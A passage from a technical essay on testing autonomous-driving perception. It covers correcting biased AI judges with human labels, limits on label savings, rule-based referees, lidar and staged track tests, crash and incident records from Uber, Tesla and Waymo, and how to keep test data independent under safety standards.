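The difference y − g is +1 on eight images, −1 on two and 0 on the rest, which gives it a variance of 0.010 − 0.006² ≈ 0.00996. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The result is

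1.6% ± 1.96 × √(0.0099/100,000 + 0.00996/1,000) ≈ 1.6% ± 0.6%

The table compares this with using the judge or the labels alone. It assumes that the judge flagged ten images in the sample, eight of them correctly, and that people counted 16 failures in all.

| Evidence | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 100,000 images | 1.0% | 0.94% to 1.06% |
| Labels alone, 1,000 images | 1.6% | 0.8% to 2.4% |
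| Judge corrected with labels | 1.6% | 1.0% to 2.2% |

The judge's own interval is about ten times narrower than the corrected one, but it leaves out the judge's bias. Having the judge score a million images would shrink its interval to ±0.02%, but the interval would still be centered on the same wrong number. The extra images would hardly change the corrected interval, because nearly all of that interval's width comes from having only 1,000 labels. To halve that width, the tester would need about 4,100 labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such samples and warns that testers who count predictions as labels will collect too few labels.

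The formula can mislead when people find no errors by the judge. The second term of the variance is then zero, and the interval shrinks back to ±0.06%. But finding no missed failures in 1,000 images is only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the judge misses failures on fewer than 0.3% of images. The true failure rate could still be almost 1.3%.

### What the correction requires of the judge

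The correction works even if the judge is poor. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), which applies the method to model evaluation, allows a model to supply the labels for its own test. If a detector graded its answers against those same answers, the judge's average failure rate would be zero. The whole estimate would then come from the correction, and it would be as good as one from the human labels alone. For an average failure rate, then, circularity between model and judge makes the judge less useful but doesn't bias the corrected result.

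*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the judge must be independent of the trusted sample. If an engineer rewrites the judge's prompt until it makes no mistakes on the 1,000 labelled images, the measured correction falls to zero, but the judge may still make many mistakes on the other 100,000. The same applies to panels of judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find errors that judges share and to choose how to combine their votes. A tester who does this needs fresh labels to correct the panel's failure rate.

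A bad judge can also make the interval wider than the labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts have little relation to the labels:

λ × (corrected rate) + (1 − λ) × (rate from labels alone)

At λ = 0 the judge has no influence. In the example, the best value of λ is about 0.78. With enough labels, this version should do no worse than the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns against assuming that noisy machine labels never hurt. The tester also has to estimate λ from the trusted sample, and a sample with only 16 failures gives a rough estimate.

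### Which images people need to see

Reviewers often check only the failures that the judge reports. In the example, they would find that two in ten are false alarms and lower the failure rate from 1.0% to 0.8%. This is further from the true rate of 1.6%, because they would not see the failures that the judge passed. The sample therefore has to include passes, even though reviewers will agree with the judge on nearly all of them.

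The sample of images that reviewers check also has to be random. If they choose images that seem interesting, or those the judge was least confident about, their average correction doesn't apply to the rest. Testers can sample some groups more heavily if they know each image's chance of selection and weight its result by the inverse of that chance. The sample can't represent images that had no chance of being selected.

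A sample drawn only from images the validator accepted leaves out any valid images it rejected. Suppose the validator accepted 100,000 images and rejected 20,000. People check 500 of the rejected images and find that 200 are valid and that the detector fails on 20 of those 200. At these rates, the validator has discarded about 8,000 valid images, and the detector fails on about 800 of them. If all the accepted images are valid and the detector fails on 1.6% of them, its failure rate over all valid images is about 2,400 in 108,000, or 2.2%. To learn this, the tester has to run the detector on rejected images, which many pipelines never do.

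Even a proper random sample mostly corrects the average. If one image in 10,000 shows an overturned lorry, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. The judge could miss every failure on overturned lorries without visibly affecting the correction. For a hazard that matters, the tester needs a separate trusted sample, such as 100 pictures whose prompts asked for an overturned lorry. People can check whether each picture shows one and whether the detector found it.

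### How many labels a judge can save

The correction helps least when the judge is no better than the model it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such a judge can save at most half of the trusted labels, however many images it processes. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited judged images, each trusted label is worth at most

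1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used alone. When the judge disagrees with the truth at least as often as the model fails, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so this factor can't exceed 2. The limit applies to every unbiased method that treats the verdicts as a black box.

For example, suppose the model fails on 2% of images and the judge is wrong on 2%. At best, the judge catches every failure and all its errors are false alarms, so it flags 4% of the images and half of those flags are wrong. Shared errors make this worse because the judge then misses real failures. The table applies the formula to the four degrees of overlap worked out earlier for these error rates.

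| Share of the model's failures that the judge hides | Value of 1,000 trusted labels |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 1,920 |
| 20% | 1,640 |
| 50% | 1,320 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

In the example with the corrected rate of 1.6%, the judge is wrong on 1.0% of images, so it is slightly better than the detector and the limit of two doesn't quite apply. For a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, Dorner and colleagues give a limit of 2/ε, which is 3.2 here, and the actual gain is about 1.6.

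In their experiments with language models, the gain stayed below two except when leading models graded much weaker ones. Earlier studies they cite rarely found gains above 50%. The limit also covers crowdworkers whose majority verdict is less accurate than the model under test. It doesn't apply when checking is much easier than the original task, so a judge given the right answer could save more.

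A high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge is useful. The judge in the example agrees with people on 99.0% of images, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 98.4%. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of *r* can overestimate or underestimate a model's overall score by as much as 1 − *r*. At 99% agreement, that is one percentage point, enough to make a 1% failure rate look like zero.

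Savings can be larger when the measurement is continuous and the simulated and real values are closely correlated. *Sim2Val* (2025) estimates a real car's average closest distance to other vehicles at intersections. It combines 138 real drives, each paired with a reconstruction of the same scene, with 781 simulated drives. Reaching the same precision with real drives alone would have required 807, nearly six times as many. The correlation was 0.995, far higher than most pass-or-fail judges could reach. But the reconstructions came from recorded driving, and a precise average distance at ordinary intersections is of little use for assessing unusual cases such as a lorry on its side.

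### Verdicts from a fixed rule

Some verdicts need no learned judge because they can be calculated directly. For example, a collision occurs when the car's outline overlaps an occupied space. In *DriveReferee*, Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a network to make such decisions has any advantage. Their driving system generates a short video of the future and a path for the car, and a referee checks the path.

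The referee simulates how the car would follow the path. At each step, it checks the car's four corners and centre against two overhead maps, one of the drivable area and one of the space that other vehicles occupy at that moment. It counts a violation whenever any of these points leaves the drivable area or enters an occupied cell. The rule itself has no learned parameters.

For comparison, the researchers trained a verifier on 66,385 paths labelled by a benchmark's official evaluator. It received the same maps, path and motion data as the rule. In each of 12,146 recorded scenes, the verifier and the rule each decided whether to replace the driving system's first path with a second candidate. The verifier scored 0.01 points lower than the rule on the benchmark's 100-point driving score, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.15 to +0.14. The two chose the same path in 83.4% of scenes.

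The learned verifier therefore showed no measurable gain over the rule. A modest gain is still possible, since the interval includes an advantage of up to 0.14 and the rule itself improved the driving score by only 0.30. But the verifier needed a large share of its training examples to come close to the rule, which needed none. Engineers can also inspect the rule and work out which cases it will miss.

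Yu and colleagues gave the rule the true maps and compared it with the official evaluator on 5,300 paths from scenes where the driving system had failed. The two agreed on 91.0% of decisions. The rule raised few false alarms, but it caught only 79% of the collisions and 63% of the departures from the drivable area, partly because it uses just five points on a coarse grid of 0.4-metre cells. These misses are a serious weakness in a judge, but there is no reason for them to coincide with a detector's tendency to mistake a pale roof for road. More points and a finer grid should also reduce them.

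The true maps are not available when the car is driving, so a network predicts both maps from the same front-camera frames that the driving system uses. If the network leaves out the overturned lorry, the referee's calculation will show a clear path, which is correct for the map it received but masks the failure just as a learned judge would. The clearance to the edge of the drivable area differed by an average of half a metre between predicted and true maps. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the maps, so at deployment only the referee's final calculation is independent of learned perception.

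Testers can avoid this when a conventional simulator or a measured recording supplies the positions, but a picture generated from a prompt has no record of them. The rule also covers only collisions and the drivable area. Checking traffic lights and lane direction requires more information about the scene, and no geometric rule can determine whether a detector correctly labeled something a bridge.

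### Labels from other sensors

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. Either can supply a label that doesn't depend on what a camera image looks like. If the camera detector and a VLM judge both mistook a pale trailer roof for road, lidar would still register a surface several metres above the asphalt.

Such labels exist only for real scenes, because a lidar can't measure a generated one. Waymo's simulated lidar data doesn't solve this, because it comes from the same world model as the camera images, so a lorry missing from one will probably be missing from the other. Testers can instead run the detector and the judge on recorded frames with lidar measurements and count how often the judge misses the detector's errors. They then have to assume that the judge behaves similarly on generated images.

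Many lidar labels come from another neural network that finds objects in the measured points, which brings learned errors back into the check. A fixed rule avoids this, for example by flagging any cluster of points more than half a metre above the road surface within the lane. The rule will raise false alarms over branches and spray, but people can review those alarms.

Engineers can also stage a scene, for example by laying a scrapped lorry across a closed test track, surveying its position, and driving towards it at different times of day. The survey gives every frame a correct label that no network produced, even when glare hides the lorry from every sensor. The cost limits how many lorries, loads and road surfaces they can try.

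Different sensors can still fail together. Dense fog and spray scatter laser light as well as visible light, and mud on a windscreen can block both a camera and a lidar behind it. Low sun can dazzle a camera and add noise to a lidar's readings. Radar works better in fog but gives a coarser picture. Some systems also discount stationary objects because bridges and road signs reflect radar so strongly, and they could discount a lorry lying still on the road for the same reason.

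The effect can be large even if such conditions are rare. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles in clear air and 40% in fog, and fog affects 5% of frames. Each then misses about 3% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the lidar still misses 27% of the obstacles that the camera detector misses, because most of those obstacles are in fog. A tester should therefore measure the lidar's reliability separately in fog, or use staged positions there.

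Rushby (2022), in *Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception*, describes another way to catch such errors, by checking whether a scene stays consistent over time. His example is a perception system that can't detect red cars. It predicts no red cars and detects none, so its predictions seem accurate until the collision. But if another vehicle passes behind the undetected car and suddenly vanishes, that is evidence that something is blocking the view. Rushby also proposes a second perception pipeline with a different design and different training data. Since both pipelines would use the same sensors, neither could detect a lorry that the fog had hidden from those sensors.

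### People as judges

Trusted labels usually come from people, and the measurements of error consistency suggest that people's mistakes overlap less with a network's than another network's mistakes do. Their labels are still imperfect. Riccio and Tonella's assessors disagreed on half of one generator's ImageNet pictures, and *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) reports that people agreed on about 80% of verdicts on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers. Judging whether a lane is blocked is usually easier than judging which of two answers is better, but a smeared shape in a generated picture can make it just as hard.

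When failures are rare, a few disputed images have a large effect on the estimated failure rate. Suppose two reviewers can't agree whether the detector was wrong on five more of the 1,000 images. The corrected rate is 1.6% if none of these count as failures and 2.1% if all of them do, a difference almost as large as the sampling error. The tester can report both figures. If a third person settles each case, the resulting single figure doesn't show that the reviewers disagreed.

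When two graders give different verdicts on the same answer, at least one is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this to build an alarm that needs no answer key. He applied it to 25 comparisons graded by GPT-4 and by a panel of people, and the pattern of their verdicts showed that at least one of the two graders was less than 50% accurate on some type of verdict. The alarm can't identify which one, and it doesn't go off if both make the same mistakes.

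Mistakes by reviewers can also make judges look worse than they are. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a reference label looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If three judges correctly recognise an overturned lorry and the reviewer misses it, the record shows three false alarms on the same picture. They propose using two references with independent errors, preferably ones that work by different mechanisms. For road scenes, these could be a person and a lidar measurement.

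Reviewers are also limited to what the tester shows them. A small copy of the picture can hide a distant obstacle, and it is hard to tell from one camera image whether a vehicle is within ten metres. If the screen shows the judge's verdict, a hurried reviewer may accept it, and the trusted label then repeats any mistake the judge made. It is safer to have reviewers describe the scene themselves first and compare their descriptions with the detector's answer afterwards.

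None of these checks adds a hazard that the generator omitted. If the generator never produces an overturned lorry, the corrected failure rate will be 1.6% whether the detector recognises every overturned lorry on the road or none.

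## Finding hazards the generator does not know

If a generator never draws a hazard unprompted, a tester has to learn about that hazard elsewhere before prompting for it. A language model can suggest road hazards, but its training text from the web overlaps with the captions used to train image generators. People probably write little about scenes they seldom photograph, so the language model may miss the same hazards.

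A second source of hazards is useful if its gaps differ from the generator's. Suppose roads present 100 kinds of hazard and the generator omits 20. A source that covers half of all hazards will supply about ten of the missing 20 if its gaps are unrelated to the generator's. If it learned from the same photographs as the generator, it may supply none, even though it also covers 50 hazards.

### Working out hazards in advance

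In a structured hazard analysis, engineers go through a system's task step by step and ask what could make each step fail. They begin with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which they designed the system. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, describe an ODD as a set of variables, such as the time of day, the weather and the distance to a pedestrian, each with a permitted range. For every combination of values o, they require the model's performance score s to reach a target τ with high probability:

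P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted chance of falling short. They distinguish a confirmed performance gap, where the model clearly misses the target, from a data gap, where there are too few images to tell. An overturned lorry in low sun would usually be a data gap. Once it is on the list, everyone can see that nobody has tested it.

This method depends on what the analysts can imagine rather than on photographs. It also takes a lot of experienced people's time, because ten variables with five values each already give nearly ten million combinations.

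Analysts can overlook even an ordinary hazard. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians not near a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

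Perception was only part of what went wrong. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

Observing the road would have shown that people walked there. Three months later, at the investigators' request, the city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch in one day, although a nearby music event probably raised the number. Crash records would have been less helpful, because they listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries there in the previous ten years.

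### Crash and incident records

Collision records can reveal hazards that the engineers did not anticipate and the generator did not produce. A crash leaves physical damage even if every model in the test pipeline would have misread the scene.

One perception weakness came to light this way in Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, which detects the road ahead using only cameras. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, it added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened in October 2024 after four crash reports.

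By March 2026 the regulator had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, dust and smoke, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

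The software that should have warned of poor visibility failed in the same conditions as the perception system. That resembles the shared blind spots of a model and its judge, but NHTSA did not examine whether the warning software and the perception system had learned from the same data. Its summary also doesn't mention tests on generated images, so the case can't show that such tests would have missed the weakness. NHTSA has stated concerns about the system but has not made a final finding of a defect. In July 2026 it asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

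When hazards are found through crash records, people may be hurt before the hazard becomes known. Rushby warns that evidence from actual driving may come too rarely and too late. Tesla began developing an update to its visibility software seven months after the fatal crash in November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

The records also often omit near misses, and they depend partly on the developer. Tesla, for example, could not identify all relevant crashes uniformly because of limitations in its data and labelling, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting.

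### Field monitoring

Developers can look for hazards in ordinary driving without waiting for a crash. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle called the data flywheel, in which the developer finds wrong predictions in real use, sends them to be relabelled, retrains the model and releases it again. According to the paper, Waymo uses a learned critic to flag poor driving in more than 100 million miles of autonomous travel.

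The scenes are real, so the generator's gaps don't matter. But a learned critic that makes the same mistake as the detector won't flag the failure. Hard braking, a driver taking over and a physical impact are safer triggers because no model has to interpret an image. They would still miss cases where a car passed close to an undetected obstacle without touching it.

Outsiders sometimes notice dangerous behavior that a developer's monitoring has not stopped. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a federal regulator then opened an investigation in response to a media report. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by then, and the regulator considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

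*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 23 illegal passes by Waymo cars. The district's evidence came from cameras mounted on its buses, which had no connection with Waymo's sensors or models. Such outside evidence also helped test the repair. Waymo said it had updated all affected cars by November 2025, but most of the violations happened later, and the regulator opened a review of the fix a year afterwards (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

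Most of these were probably not perception failures. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that a car could determine that it was blocking the bus and should move on, even though its sensors were fully functional. In one case, described in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car stopped and queried a human remote assistant about whether the school bus had active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered no. Investigators could identify the error because they had video of the bus's flashing lights and extended stop arms.

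Field monitoring needs many vehicles, a lot of storage and people to review the data that the triggers select. It also exposes the public to a system whose hazards are still unknown, and it covers only the roads and seasons the fleet drives in.

### Estimating what the records lack

Incident records can also indicate how many hazards are still missing from them. Suppose a safety team sorts 500 incident records into types and finds that 40 records are the only one of their type. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next incident is of an unseen type as

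N₁ / N = 40 / 500 = 8%

where N is the number of records and N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. To see why this works, take one record out of the pile and treat it as if it had just arrived. It would look new if none of the other 499 records were of the same type, which is true for 40 of the 500.

About 8% of further incidents should therefore be of a type not yet seen, although the share will fall as the team collects more records. The estimate assumes that the incidents are independent and that future ones come from the same roads, vehicles and reporting process. The estimate could be far too low if the software is updated, the fleet spends its first winter in a snowy city, or the reporting process repeatedly misses one kind of incident.

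The result also depends on how the team groups hazards into types. Five overturned lorries count as one type seen five times if the team groups them together, but as five types seen once each if it separates them by load. The team should define its categories before it counts. Even then, it can't tell from the estimate which types are missing or how dangerous they are.

The same calculation on 500 generated incidents would estimate how often the generator will produce a type it has not produced before. If the generator kept repeating a few scenes, no type would appear only once, so the estimate would be zero and the lack of variety would look like complete coverage.

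### Staged encounters on a test track

Staging a known hazard on a test track provides real images of it before anyone encounters it on the road, with a surveyed position as the label. But people choose what to stage, so the track tests will omit any hazard that isn't on their list.

Staged tests can also put a limit on the failure rate. If the detector fails on a share p of encounters, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

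(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table gives the exact bounds.

| Independent encounters without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 encounters without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the detector fails on at most about 1% of such encounters. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

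The bound holds only if the encounters are independent and representative of those on the road, and the tester recognises every failure. Suppose engineers arrange the lorry in 30 different ways and drive past each arrangement ten times. If the outcome depends only on the arrangement, they have 30 independent encounters rather than 300, and the bound is nearly 10%. If they tested all 30 arrangements in dry daylight, the bound doesn't apply to rain or darkness.

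Staging hazards on a track is expensive, but waiting to meet them in traffic would usually cost much more. If a car meets an overturned lorry once in every million kilometres, 300 encounters would take about 300 million kilometres of driving. A track team that staged ten new arrangements a day could complete 300 in 30 days.

A tester could also enter 100,000 generated images with no recorded failures into the formula and get a bound of 0.003%. But that bound would apply only to recorded failures on further images from the same generator, so it would not cover scenes the generator doesn't produce or failures the judge misses. Even with perfect labels, the images would not be a random sample of real encounters.

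### Physics-based rendering

A physics-based renderer calculates how light travels from its source to the camera via the surfaces in a scene. People supply the shapes and material properties, so the renderer needs no training photographs. It can also show effects that nobody specified. For example, if an engineer specifies a wet trailer roof, a low sun and the camera position, the renderer may produce a reflection that hides the trailer's edge. An image generator would have to learn such effects from its training images.

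Most of the effort goes into building accurate models of objects and materials. Rendering spilled milk, for example, requires simulating how it flows as well as how it reflects light. The renderer also leaves out anything its makers did not model, such as dirt on the lens. Error rates on rendered images can differ from those on real images, and Moustafa and colleagues warn that training on synthetic images alone may limit how well a model works in the real world.

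A renderer can still help test for hazards identified by another source. The Adver-City dataset, which Abbaspour and colleagues describe, uses the CARLA simulator to recreate dangerous road layouts from real accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. The reports determine which layouts to test, and the simulator supplies images with exact labels.

Rendered images are no longer an independent check on a generator that has learned from them. ReSim and Xiaomi's world model both learned about accidents partly from CARLA, so if either model's version of a collision matched CARLA's, that would be weak evidence that either version is right.

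### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design can't cope with the situation. A condition that exposes such a weakness is called a triggering condition. Moustafa and colleagues express a triggering condition as a set of inputs on which the model's probability of error exceeds a chosen threshold.

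The standard separates scenarios that developers know from those they don't, and hazardous scenarios from harmless ones. Developers can test a known hazardous scenario directly and reduce its risk. They have to search for unknown ones and show that the risk from those they haven't found is acceptably low. The Good-Turing estimate and the bound from staged encounters can each supply part of the evidence that this remaining risk is low enough.

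Generated images mostly help with known hazards. They can sometimes reveal unknown ones, such as the orange minivans that Metzen and colleagues found, but that search covered only the five properties the researchers had chosen to vary.

Gauerhof (2024) points out in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 states explicitly how to ensure the safety of learned functions. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, deals more directly with data. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it sets out a lifecycle for datasets, from requirements and design through verification to maintenance after release. Maintenance includes monitoring the system in use and updating the data as conditions change.

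Completeness and independence are two dataset properties it requires that matter especially here. Completeness means that the data covers the intended range of inputs, including safety-critical scenarios. A dataset without night scenes is incomplete if the car is supposed to drive at night. Independence means that information does not leak between datasets through shared sources or collection methods. Developers violate it, for example, when they put neighbouring frames of one video into both the training and test sets.

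If a generator learned from the training images, the test set it produces shares a source with the training set. The test set could still pass a simple check for independence, because none of its images appears in the training set. Abbaspour and colleagues' description of independence seems broad enough to cover this case, although their examples concern recorded data.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls for a safety case from the developer, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. It also calls for independent assessment and for field data to check whether the argument still holds once the product is in use. The assessor would have to ask which images the generator, the validator and the judge were trained on, because the assessor's independence doesn't make the data independent.

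### From one incident to many test images

An independent source usually supplies few examples of a hazard, but a generator can produce thousands of variations on them. A tester could start with a glare crash like those in the Tesla investigation. The time and location of the crash give the angle of the sun, and the vehicle's data may show the distance to the car ahead. The tester can then use the generator to vary the vehicle ahead, the road surface and the surrounding traffic while keeping the sun in the same position.

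The tester next needs real images to check whether the generator has reproduced the hazard. Suppose engineers stage 60 of the variations on a track, using the same type of camera in low sun, and the detector misses the vehicle ahead in 24 of them. If it misses the vehicle in only 3 of the 60 matching generated images, the generator has probably made the glare too mild. The detector's success on the other generated images would then be poor evidence that it can handle glare.

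The result would be much more encouraging if the detector failed on the generated versions of 22 of the same 24 scenes and on few of the others. The tester could then use the remaining variations to look for conditions that make the problem worse, and stage the worst of them to confirm the failures. But this check supports trusting the generator only on variations similar to those staged on the track. If all 60 scenes had a car ahead, the tester would still have to assume that the generator also draws glare correctly around an overturned lorry.

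### When incident images become training data

After a crash, the developer has good reason to train the detector on the recording. But if the detector then passes a test on the same images, that is weak evidence that it can recognise the hazard elsewhere, because it may have learned only those images. If the developer also trains the generator, the validator and the judge on them, the whole pipeline will have learned about the hazard from one example.

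Footage on the public web can reach many developers at once. XPeng already turns dashcam videos from the internet into training examples. According to Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the network FSD uses to process images was trained on "millions of internet videos". The notes don't identify the videos, so an outside tester can't know whether a particular crash was among them.

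To keep an incident independent, a team has to hold back the whole incident from training, not just the test frames, because other frames from the same drive show nearly the same scene. Generated variations of the incident also have to stay out of training, since they reproduce its content. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a related problem in two mapping datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test drives often covered the same places. Measured performance dropped significantly when researchers used different places for training and testing.

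The rule must apply to every learned part of the pipeline. If the judge was trained on the images but the detector was not, the judge may do unusually well on them, and its errors on other examples of the hazard will remain hidden. A developer can use automated comparison to find near copies in its own data, but not in the private training data of another company's judge.

Holding incidents back also leaves fewer examples for training. If a company has 50 incidents and withholds ten, a detector that handles all ten still has an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate, even if the ten are independent and representative. With nine crashes, as in the Tesla investigation, the company could hardly spare enough for a useful estimate. It can reduce the safety risk of withholding an incident by telling the engineers about the hazard and having them stage new examples for training. It can then use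 the original incident to test whether the detector handles the hazard beyond those examples.

The withheld images also become less useful with repeated use. If engineers adjust the detector after every test until it passes, they have fitted it to the test even though it never trained on the images. A separate group should therefore keep the images, record each use and give the developers only as much detail as they need. When a serious failure requires the developers to study the images, that incident becomes development data, and the group needs a new incident for later tests.

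Once a bystander posts footage of a crash online, a team can't keep it out of future training data. The team can use the footage to test models whose training data was collected before the crash, but only until developers retrain those models on newer data.
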